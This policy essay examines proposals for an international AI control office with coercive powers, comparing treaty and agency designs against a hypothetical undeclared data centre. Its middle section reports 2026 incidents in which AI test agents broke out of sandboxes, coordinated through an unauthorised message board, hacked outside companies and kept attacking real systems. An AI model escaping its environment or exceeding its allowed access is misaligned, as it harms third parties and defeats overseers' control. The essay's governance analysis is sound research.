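# An international AI control office with police, intelligence and military powers: proposals and problems

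## What an AI control office would be

An AI control office would be an agency that enforces limits on advanced artificial intelligence, using some or all of the powers of police, intelligence services and the military. No such body exists. It could belong to one government or to a group of states. It would find and stop AI development that a law or treaty forbids, even if the developer hid the work or refused to end it. The idea comes mainly from researchers and campaigners who think some AI systems are too dangerous to build for now, and therefore have to say what should happen if somebody builds one anyway.

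Existing international AI bodies study, discuss and cooperate. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits an earlier UN report with prompting both. Later in July, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists its functions as matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, aligning standards and sharing science. None of these involves inspection or enforcement, and the agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI. Magliveras also holds that the UN processes cannot produce binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. In late November the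 UN Secretary-General was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by 22 leaders and ministers, asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for standards and verification, which would have far less power than an agency with detectives or soldiers.

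### What the office would be looking for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write, program and do research. Because the most capable systems change, a ban on "frontier AI" without a numerical threshold would cover different systems each year. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use a stricter definition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*: AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The institute wants governments to halt progress towards such systems. Those who want a ban believe that, on either definition, it would be too late to act once superintelligence existed, so an enforcer would have to act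 earlier, on things such as chips, buildings and research.

Most of these proposals are driven by fear of a loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot reliably stop or correct them. A limited case has already occurred. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps without supervision) broke out of the environments in which OpenAI was testing them. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to the UN panel's account in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Scher and colleagues have in mind a far more severe case, in which AI systems are capable enough to disempower humanity permanently.

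Developers train a model by running a program that goes through a very large body of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of chip cluster, above which a rule applies. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaving smaller ones unregulated. By the estimates they cite, the upper limit is strict enough to rule out training runs like those behind two models that anyone can already download, the Chinese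 model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

The operations run on AI chips, specialised processors that perform many calculations at once. The chips sit in data centres, buildings with the power and cooling to keep thousands of them running. Their computing power is often measured against that of Nvidia's H100 chip. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

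An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves half that rate, 16 chips need about four years to reach the threshold of 10²⁴ operations, while 4,000 chips need less than six days. For now, then, a secret project worth worrying about needs a building and a lot of electricity.

That may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. That is the bottom of the monitored range, and 16 chips could complete the training in about two weeks. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research on algorithms as well as the use of chips. A control office would have to be far more intrusive to find forbidden training in a back room, or a forbidden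 idea in a researcher's notebook, than to police a few hundred large buildings.

### The three powers

Police powers are the legal authority to enter and search premises, seize property, arrest people, and bring charges against people or firms. Officers with a warrant might enter a data centre, copy the records of its training runs, take the chips as evidence and charge the directors. These powers require a law that already binds the suspect and, in most legal systems, a court that will hear the case afterwards. They also require a suspect whom officers can arrest, and officers cannot arrest a government that runs the forbidden project itself.

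Intelligence powers would let the office collect and analyse information without the consent of the people or organisations concerned. It could use them to uncover secrets, such as where a missing consignment of chips went, who is paying for a building's electricity, or what a training run is for. The methods include intercepting messages, using informants, studying satellite images and covertly accessing computer networks. Intelligence work produces judgements, usually uncertain ones, and cannot stop anything unless another official decides to act on them.

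Military powers are the authority to use armed force or destructive cyberattacks against a state or an armed group. Attacking a private company's data centre falls under this definition if the state where it is located has not consented, because the attack is then a use of force against that state. If the state consents, the same operation looks more like a heavily equipped police raid.

A single tool can serve more than one of these powers. Someone who breaks into a data centre's network to read its logs is using intelligence powers, but if the intruder then erases the weights or wrecks the cooling system, perhaps with one more command, the operation becomes an attack. Getting information from researchers can also involve different powers. An interview that the researcher is free to decline needs none of the three, an interview under threat of prosecution needs police powers, and a tap on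 the researcher's telephone needs intelligence powers, or police powers if a court has authorised it for a criminal case. Economic sanctions fall outside the three powers because they are pressure by one state on another, though customs officers who seize smuggled chips are using police powers.

An agency counts as a control office if it enforces limits on advanced AI with police, intelligence or military powers, even if it has only one of them. Few proposals give it all three. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues is more typical of the published designs. Intelligence services and domestic police would look for chips, inspectors would monitor the chips once found, and individual states would keep the means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project that continued anyway. An office with its own detectives, analysts and armed forces is best understood as the extreme case. It is still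 useful to consider, because even when the powers are divided among several bodies, somebody has to hold each one and somebody has to decide when to use it.

### Regulators, inspectorates, deterrence and joint projects

Several other arrangements are also called AI control, including regulation. A regulator applies rules to firms that operate in the open. Depending on the law, it may issue licences, demand documents or impose fines. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets authorities demand documents from developers and fine them, but does not require a licence to build a model. Some regulators can also search offices, so their powers partly overlap with those of the police. A control office would differ from a regulator mostly in the kind of developer it deals with. Regulation works tolerably well on a company that has an address, a reputation and customers it wants to keep, while a control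 office would exist to deal with developers that register nothing and refuse to pay fines.

An inspectorate is a body that checks compliance at places a state has agreed to open, and reports what it finds. This is the core of verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing prohibited AI research, assigns this work to "verification authorities". These might be a technical body with staff from certain signatory countries, and their inspectors do specific monitoring or inspection tasks. Neither the authorities nor their inspectors have the authority to shut anything down. If a state refuses entry, an inspectorate can report the refusal, which may matter a great deal politically but does not interrupt a training run.

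Deterrence between states needs no agency. In one version, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and the threat is supposed to keep each of them from trying. MAIM relies entirely on intelligence and military powers, but every government keeps its own and decides for itself when to use them. It doesn't need a common rule either. A state would sabotage a rival because it feared the rival's progress, whereas a control office would, at least on paper, act when someone breached a limit that applies to everybody.

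A joint international project would build or study advanced AI on behalf of its members. *Taking control* (2023) proposes one called MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, and likens it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks. Scientists from every signatory country would work at the consortium on AI safety. It would also set up emergency infrastructure that world leaders could use to swiftly halt AI development or deployment, which goes some way towards enforcement. But the leaders would do the halting, and a laboratory that maintains this infrastructure is a different institution from one that searches for people who have avoided being connected to it.

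Researchers have tended to keep these functions apart. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, with separate headings for coordinating regulation, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies and doing joint research. A control office belongs under enforcement and overlaps with emergency response. The review also counts informal clubs of states such as the G7 as institutions, alongside organisations with a founding treaty and a permanent staff. That broad definition is harmless for most purposes, but it obscures a difference that matters for a control office, since a club can agree that its members will enforce a rule without employing any enforcement officers itself.

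### The case of the undeclared data centre

Suppose an international agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires its members to declare every large cluster of AI chips. Countries A and B have both signed it. The government of A begins to suspect that a company in B is training a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre.

Its evidence is suggestive but not proof. Some 4,000 chips, worth around $125 million, left a distributor and never appeared in any registry. A former warehouse outside one of B's cities has begun to draw several megawatts of electricity, which is about right for a site holding those chips, since they alone would need nearly three. An engineer who used to run large training projects has moved to the city and stopped publishing. But the chips may be in a third country, and the warehouse may hold some other business that uses a lot of power. Or it may hold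 the missing chips and use them only to run a finished model for paying customers. That would be a failure to declare the site but not forbidden training, and it is hard to tell from outside the building whether chips are running a model or training one.

B's government denies that the data centre exists. A cannot tell whether the company has fooled B's officials, whether they know about it and are ignoring it, or whether the project is the government's own. The last possibility is plausible, since Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects in member countries among the main threats to their own scheme, along with countries that never join. A has little time to find out, because if the suspicion is correct, the run could pass the legal limit in under a week and reach ten times the limit in about two months.

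The suspected training run raises three questions of authority. The first is who may investigate what is in the warehouse, since the people who know have every reason to keep quiet. The second is who may enter. Only someone inside with the machines, or with access to their records, is likely to settle whether they are training a model, and the state where the building stands says there is nothing to see. The third is who may stop the run if the suspicion proves right, or if nobody can settle it before the run ends.

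## The argument that advanced AI calls for coercive powers

To settle what is happening in the warehouse, an outsider might have to enter it against the wishes of its owner and of B's government. The case for giving anyone that authority rests on the danger of what may be inside. Writers on AI risk usually state only parts of the argument, but a complete version needs five steps:

1. One sufficiently dangerous AI system, built anywhere, could harm everyone.
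2. A developer who makes its own system safe does not stop others from building a dangerous one.
3. Unless someone stops them, somebody will build it.
4. Promises and agreed inspections will not stop a determined builder.
5. So some body must be able to find the builder and stop the work.

The fifth statement follows from the first four only with two further assumptions, that such a body could succeed and that it would do less harm than it prevented. A person can accept every claim about the danger and still reject the conclusion by doubting either assumption.

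### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known general form of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which mentions AI only in passing. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful to a degree, or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks luck, rather than care, explains why nobody has yet drawn a black one.

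Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which a nuclear bomb could be made from a battery, some metal and a little glass. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's version, the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have reached the same idea, and no government could have cleared its cities of glass and metal. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

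The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, even ones that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and governments pursue their own interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even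 at great cost to themselves.

A world in this condition could be vulnerable in four ways, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people bring it about | Nuclear bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Policing that catches almost every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance that binds states |
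| 2b | A great many people each gain from a slightly damaging act | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with stricter policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning users set it off | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before the first use |

Bostrom places a race to superintelligence under type 2a. Competition could force the leading developer to either launch its AI before it is safe or lose the lead to somebody who will take greater risks. AI could also belong under type 1 if better algorithms made dangerous systems cheap enough for small groups to train. A control office may not help with type 0, in which, by Bostrom's definition, the key actors would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they sincerely believe the benefits exceed the harms. An office that shared their mistaken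 belief would approve the project.

Bostrom considers two gentler remedies before policing. He thinks a complete halt to technological development would itself be a catastrophe, but that it makes sense to slow particularly dangerous work and speed up protective work. Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many malicious people a new technology would have to empower before it devastated civilisation. Halving the number of malicious people is a change of less than a third of one order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, halving the number removes only about 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, which is roughly Bostrom's own figure.

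The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance, which Bostrom pairs because each fills a gap in the other. A state with perfect control over its citizens may itself be dangerous, and he suspects that stronger domestic surveillance could worsen conflict between states. A treaty among well-meaning states does not help a government that cannot catch a small group in a laboratory. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that declined to monitor its citizens closely, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would put every other state at risk. For nuclear weapons, he imagines a global institution that inspects as intrusively as necessary and might keep its own arsenal in case a state tried to rearm. Such an institution comes close to a control office with police, intelligence and military powers.

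Bostrom holds that a general ability to survive black balls would require far more preventive policing and global governance, and that this is a reason in their favour. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, which he leaves open, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also declines to judge whether the two remedies would be good on balance. He illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He says it would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, but he does not recommend building it. He is firmer about timing, arguing that such a system would take years to set up, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so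 a government that waits for clear evidence may act too late.

Campaigners who apply this reasoning to AI overlook two points. First, Bostrom argues for the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. Firms openly train large models with investors' money, and a rule against doing so would be contested, unlike the rule against mass murder. Second, the hypothesis does not favour an international office over a national one. Bostrom says that one dominant superpower imposing its will in an emergency would meet its requirements.

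### Whether one system could harm everyone

Sceptics point out that past predictions of catastrophe have often failed. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has written on AI for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, recalls that in 1951 Bertrand Russell expected human life to end before the close of the century unless a single government held all the major weapons. No such government was formed, and humanity survived the century.

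However, surviving a danger does not show that it was small. Bostrom cites one estimate that the two superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, and President Kennedy's belief that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war was between one in three and one in two. He also reports that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, prominent scholars of international security, think the probability was very low throughout the Cold War. The period is therefore weak evidence, even about nuclear weapons. There is now some direct evidence about AI.

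The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a cybersecurity test, and no human had directed them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of their behaviour to impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions on other companies' systems. Some already had the answer but wrongly believed that the grader would reject it, so they carried on needlessly for days. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI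 connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents across six of them, about one run in 23,500, according to Tarre's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could already reach the internet, which Anthropic blamed on misconfigured third-party environments. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. An internal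 research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

These cases suggest that AI agents could harm outsiders without any malicious person behind them, but they are weak evidence that AI could harm everyone. The losses were small, and both companies had removed protections for the tests. OpenAI's models ran under reduced safeguards, while Anthropic says that its models had their safety training but lacked the monitoring and misuse filters that it normally deploys. An AI that can steal a database would need several more abilities to permanently end human control, including the ability to carry on after the company has shut down the runs. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot", which seems about right.

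Even a dangerous system might do limited harm if its potential victims could protect themselves. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew this lesson from the attack on his company. In a statement in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he argued that no company working in secret would solve AI safety, and called for broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere". OpenAI similarly said that models good at hacking can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Defence has a large advantage over policing because it works against an attacker whom nobody has identified. But defenders have to keep up, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed anything.

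Defence is also more promising for software than for human bodies. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, recount how a small drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, many of them predicted to be far more toxic than the nerve agent VX. They worry that AI will lead to weapons against which there is no defence. If it does, resilience can reduce the damage but cannot replace prevention. Much of the argument for coercion depends on whether such weapons emerge, which nobody yet knows.

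### Local and global solutions

Most technical research on AI safety tries to make a particular system do what its developers intend, or to confine it. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) calls this a local solution. A global solution would ensure that no AI anywhere causes a catastrophe. The paper sorts possible global solutions by how many advanced AIs would exist: none, because states enforce a ban or the technology stalls; one, which stops dangerous rivals from being created; or many, which keep one another in check. In a further group of solutions, humans become part of the AI system.

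Even a perfect local solution may not solve the global problem, because if one laboratory learns to build safe systems, a less careful laboratory can still build an unsafe one. Restraint by only some countries may not solve it either. Turchin and his co-authors point out that a single country can speed up AI development alone, but slowing it down takes global cooperation, and that countries outside a freeze could exploit it.

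Local solutions can spread, though. A developer could publish its safety methods or sell them as a service, much as firms sell antivirus software. Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe a future in which researchers learn to align a broad class of systems with their creators' intentions, leaving developers little reason to build anything outside that class for a modest gain in ability. Hardly anyone would then need to be coerced. This outcome depends on the safe design arriving first and being nearly as cheap and capable as the unsafe one.

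The many-AI approach would also avoid the need for a central office. Turchin and his co-authors compare a network of AIs to an immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit. But the network would be a kind of AI police, and people would have to trust it to find mutual cooperation worthwhile.

The July incident illustrates the limits of local safety, because Hugging Face was harmed by a model that it had not built and whose tests it did not control. OpenAI has since added stronger isolation and monitoring. Those measures protect outsiders from OpenAI's agents, but the company expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

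### Whether somebody will build it

The claim that somebody will build a dangerous system rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose that each of several developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of going ahead. With five developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, and with fifty it is about 92 per cent. This is true even if none of them is malicious or unusually reckless. Bostrom and his colleagues call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse: when many well-meaning people can each take a step alone, the decision falls to whoever most overestimates its value.

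The calculation depends on the assumptions that there are many developers and that they act independently. Emery‑Xu and colleagues observed in 2024 that training at the frontier cost about $100 million in computing power, that few companies provided this computing power, and that a single firm, ASML, made machines essential for the most advanced chips. They also think a leading developer might get so far ahead that others give up. With only a handful of developers, all known to one another and to their governments, persuasion and ordinary regulation have a fair chance of working. Falling computing costs would gradually remove this advantage.

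Developers also influence one another, for better and worse. In 1940 Szilard persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea for a plutonium bomb. In a race, however, each developer's progress gives the others a reason to hurry. On present evidence, it is more plausible that somebody will eventually build a dangerous system than that somebody will do so at any particular time. To justify using very strong powers, an office would need to show that somebody will build one at a particular time.

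### Why promises and inspections might fail

A developer might keep to a limit because colleagues would shun anyone who broke it, because the law would punish them, or because other states would retaliate. Emery‑Xu and colleagues examine the forms of governance that rely on these pressures and describe how each could fail.

Professional norms are the mildest form of control. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for research on recombinant DNA, which shaped the field for years. The norms did not stop a scientist from later producing gene-edited babies. Peer pressure works on people who want their peers' approval, and is likely to stop working when the reward is a fortune or a military lead. National standards add legal penalties, but they are hard to enforce against a country's own defence establishment, and a government that fears losing a race has a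 reason to relax them.

Agreements between states have other difficulties. Under a non-proliferation regime, a few powers keep the technology and stop it from spreading. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this the most feasible option, but it would not prevent a dangerous race among those powers. Limits on all states, with inspections, would address that race, but only if inspectors discovered cheating early enough for other states to act before it changed the balance of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which major powers accepted such limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but they had nuclear weapons to rely on instead, and the Soviet Union violated the convention anyway.

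States often keep their promises to each other because they expect to be punished if they cheat. If advanced AI gave the first state to cheat a decisive advantage, the others might be unable to punish it, which is a reason to doubt that promises about AI would hold.

If a "determined" builder means one whom no promise or inspection could stop, the premise is true by definition. The important question is how many builders are like this and how many would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. Even a fallible inspector can deter the second group. Few countries have built nuclear weapons although the barriers to doing so have fallen, and Emery‑Xu and colleagues attribute much of this restraint to norms. They expect norms to be too weak in the early days of transformative AI but to help sustain an agreement in later decades.

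The incidents of 2026 provide almost no evidence that inspections fail, because neither company was evading an inspector and both published what had happened. An outside inspector with the right to read OpenAI's records might have understood in May what the company's leaders still missed in early July. This is a reasonable argument for creating an inspectorate, but it offers little support for using armed force.

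### From danger to coercion

Police or soldiers would not necessarily succeed where inspections failed. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American study of how to control atomic energy, saw no prospect of security in a system that relied on "inspection and similar police-like methods". It proposed that an international body do the dangerous work itself. Emery‑Xu and colleagues revive this option for AI because a monopoly could need less intrusive monitoring than limits on everyone. However, a state might capture the body, or the body might seize power. Still, a person who accepts all four premises can reasonably prefer joint ownership to a larger police force.

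Thierer rejects centralisation in either form. He thinks a worldwide AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work, and that bans or pauses would be largely futile because many nations will not agree to them. He grants that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses. He prefers a decentralised approach in which developers build safety in from the start, governments, firms and professional bodies coordinate continuously, and further innovation solves most of the problems that innovation creates. He also warns that trying to remove one existential risk can create another, as he thinks the world government Russell wanted would have done.

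Decentralised governance has a good record with technologies whose failures people can survive and learn from, and most harms from AI are probably of that kind. But it is poorly suited to a failure that permits no second attempt. The disagreement with Thierer therefore depends on whether one system could harm everyone, which the evidence of 2026 does not settle. Thierer also objects that nations will not agree. If he is right, the world may have to manage without an enforcer even if it needs one.

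The warning about new risks is harder to answer. Bostrom concedes that powerful surveillance and global governance could end in permanent tyranny, but replies that a careful scheme begun in calm times might prevent a harsher one begun in panic. That is possible, but it assumes that governments would stop at the careful scheme. The balance of harms also depends on who is building the AI. If a company is hiding from a government that would gladly stop it, detectives and a warrant may be enough, and the added danger is modest. A major power running its own project could turn away detectives as easily as inspectors. To stop it, an office would have to be ready to risk war, perhaps nuclear war, over a system that might have proved harmless.

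## The designs that have been proposed

Few of the published designs for an AI agency would give it the power to start a war. Most leave force to national governments, and some don't provide for force at all. The designs differ in who gathers information, who may enter a site, who punishes a violation and who decides. A useful test of each is how it would handle the suspected data centre in country B, which may be the government's own project.

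### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose the mildest design, an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. They model it on the international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. Each country would write the IAIO's standards into its own law and license frontier models, the firms that train them, and large data centres. The IAIO would judge whether the country had the right laws and could enforce them, without needing to know what was happening in any particular building.

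National regulators would therefore gather almost all the information about firms and make any visits. The IAIO would monitor firms itself only if the state concerned asked it to. This service is intended for countries that cannot afford their own technical regulator. Trager and colleagues would keep international staff out of the leading laboratories because anyone who checks a model's safety thoroughly is likely to learn how the developer built it, and might pass that knowledge to a rival state.

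A firm that broke the rules would face penalties from its own government. A country that failed to enforce them would lose its certificate. Other countries would then refuse to import goods whose supply chains include its AI, and could also stop selling it chips. Collective sanctions often fail because each state would like the others to bear the cost, so Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade ban itself a condition of certification. A government that wanted to spare an offender would then have to change its own law and risk losing its certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few large markets left, the arrangement could be reduced to voluntary trade rules or end altogether.

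A governing board would make the decisions. Choosing its members would be hard because the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over nuclear proliferation or air safety. One solution would be to reserve seats for whichever states have the most advanced AI industries at the time, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Less advanced states, technical experts and civil society would hold other seats.

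In the warehouse case, only B's own regulator could go in. Country A could complain to the IAIO, which might eventually conclude that B does not control its companies and withdraw B's certificate. That is a serious threat to a country that depends on selling AI products, but a weak one to a government that expects superintelligence to make it independent of trade. If the warehouse belongs to B's army, the IAIO has no role, because Trager and colleagues exclude military and intelligence projects. They do so partly because they expect the serious risks to appear first in private firms and partly because they think arms control will take longer to negotiate.

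### Agencies modelled on the IAEA

The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. Two proposals for an AI agency start from this example but draw on it differently.

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, mainly borrows the political bargain behind nuclear control. States that lacked nuclear technology got help with its peaceful uses in return for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons, and an International Artificial Intelligence Agency could offer something similar. The agency would uphold a few "red lines". The main one would forbid autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and AI that poses a real risk of being uncontrollable or impossible to contain. Another would require states to prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

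The agency would set safety standards, collect and share information about rogue systems, and coordinate the response to an emergency, none of which involves entering premises. Chesterman leaves enforcement to states, with the UN Security Council as a last resort if an emergency threatened international peace. As a model for decision-making, he points to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a subset of member states that meets five times a year and has allowed the IAEA to work more effectively than an annual assembly of all members would.

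If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both reported to an information exchange of this kind in July 2026, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents' attack sooner. But the exchange would depend on what others chose to report, and Chesterman does not expect a state to admit readily to having lost control of an AI, especially if it might escape blame. He also concedes that the nuclear bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and that weaponised AI will probably be neither.

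Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants inspections eventually. His International AI Agency would monitor firms and their data centres, whereas the IAIO would certify countries. It would grow out of the government institutes that already test AI models. These institutes would first agree on how to test, and governments would turn the results into common standards. The agency would then check whether companies had kept their promises, starting with the documents they publish.

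Remote monitoring would come next. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors would visit only in the last phase, and even then they might examine just a few randomly chosen racks to make sure nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model inspection arrangement.

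National regulators would halt unauthorised training and penalise the firms responsible. To put pressure on states, Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Only a few governments would need to take part, since the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country could not rely on a stockpile for long, because chips become outdated within a few years.

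However, export controls are too slow to interrupt a training run that takes weeks, because the 4,000 chips in the warehouse have already arrived and the controls would only deny B the next generation. Membership is a larger problem. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because the two powers are generally antagonistic, China objects to the existing export controls and Western countries fear espionage. Such an agency could reassure the allies about one another but would have no right to visit the laboratories that worry them most. The scheme also assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous data centres. Belfield says the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed that need.

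### Treaties in which states keep the means of force

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues forbids some AI development outright, so it has to provide for states that refuse to stop. It creates two main bodies. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy and approves inspections. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training runs and classifies research as permitted or forbidden. The council appoints a Director-General for four years to run the technical body. In an emergency, the Director-General can tighten some of the technical limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

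Much of the information would come from national intelligence services. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the technical body its own intelligence service, because a self-sufficient one would be unprecedented and states would have every reason to spy on possible violators anyway. Their design would also rely on whistleblowers. Members would have to offer informants and their families asylum, and non-disclosure clauses and any other contract terms that restricted whistleblowing would be void. Everything the technical body learned would go, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. This might persuade the two powers to trust the system, but it would also give them a view of every other member's AI industry.

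Inspectors would have continuing access to declared data centres. A training run above a certain size could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. For an undeclared site like the warehouse, the agreement would let a member with credible information request a challenge inspection. B would have to open the building within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

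These deadlines are short for arms control, but only just short enough to catch a training run as it passes the agreement's limit. If A first asked B for an explanation, B would have five days to give one. With another day for access, inspectors could enter on the sixth day at the earliest, about when 4,000 chips would complete the largest training run the agreement allows. They would still arrive long before the run reached ten times that size, unless the council had spent weeks debating.

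The council might also refuse to order a challenge inspection. The decision requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The procedure is strong if B is a small country and the two powers agree, but if B is one of the two powers, A has to rely on its own spies. Scher and colleagues accept this inequality because no agreement would work without both countries, and because a small council can change the rules quickly.

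*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). Each member would have one vote in a conference of all members. The agency's council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A majority of the council, eight votes if everyone is present, could order a challenge inspection, and no state would have a veto.

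The ISIA could formally send its own inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre against that government's wishes, but the inspected state would keep some control because it must approve the members of the team. Both texts also limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. The ISIA would share less information than the body that Scher and colleagues propose, keeping what it knew about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. A great power might reasonably prefer the veto to this confidentiality, which is one reason to think the ISIA, the more equal design, would be harder to bring about.

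The two drafts treat punishment in almost the same way. Each member would need a domestic agency that penalises people and organisations for forbidden research. To punish a state, the council could demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

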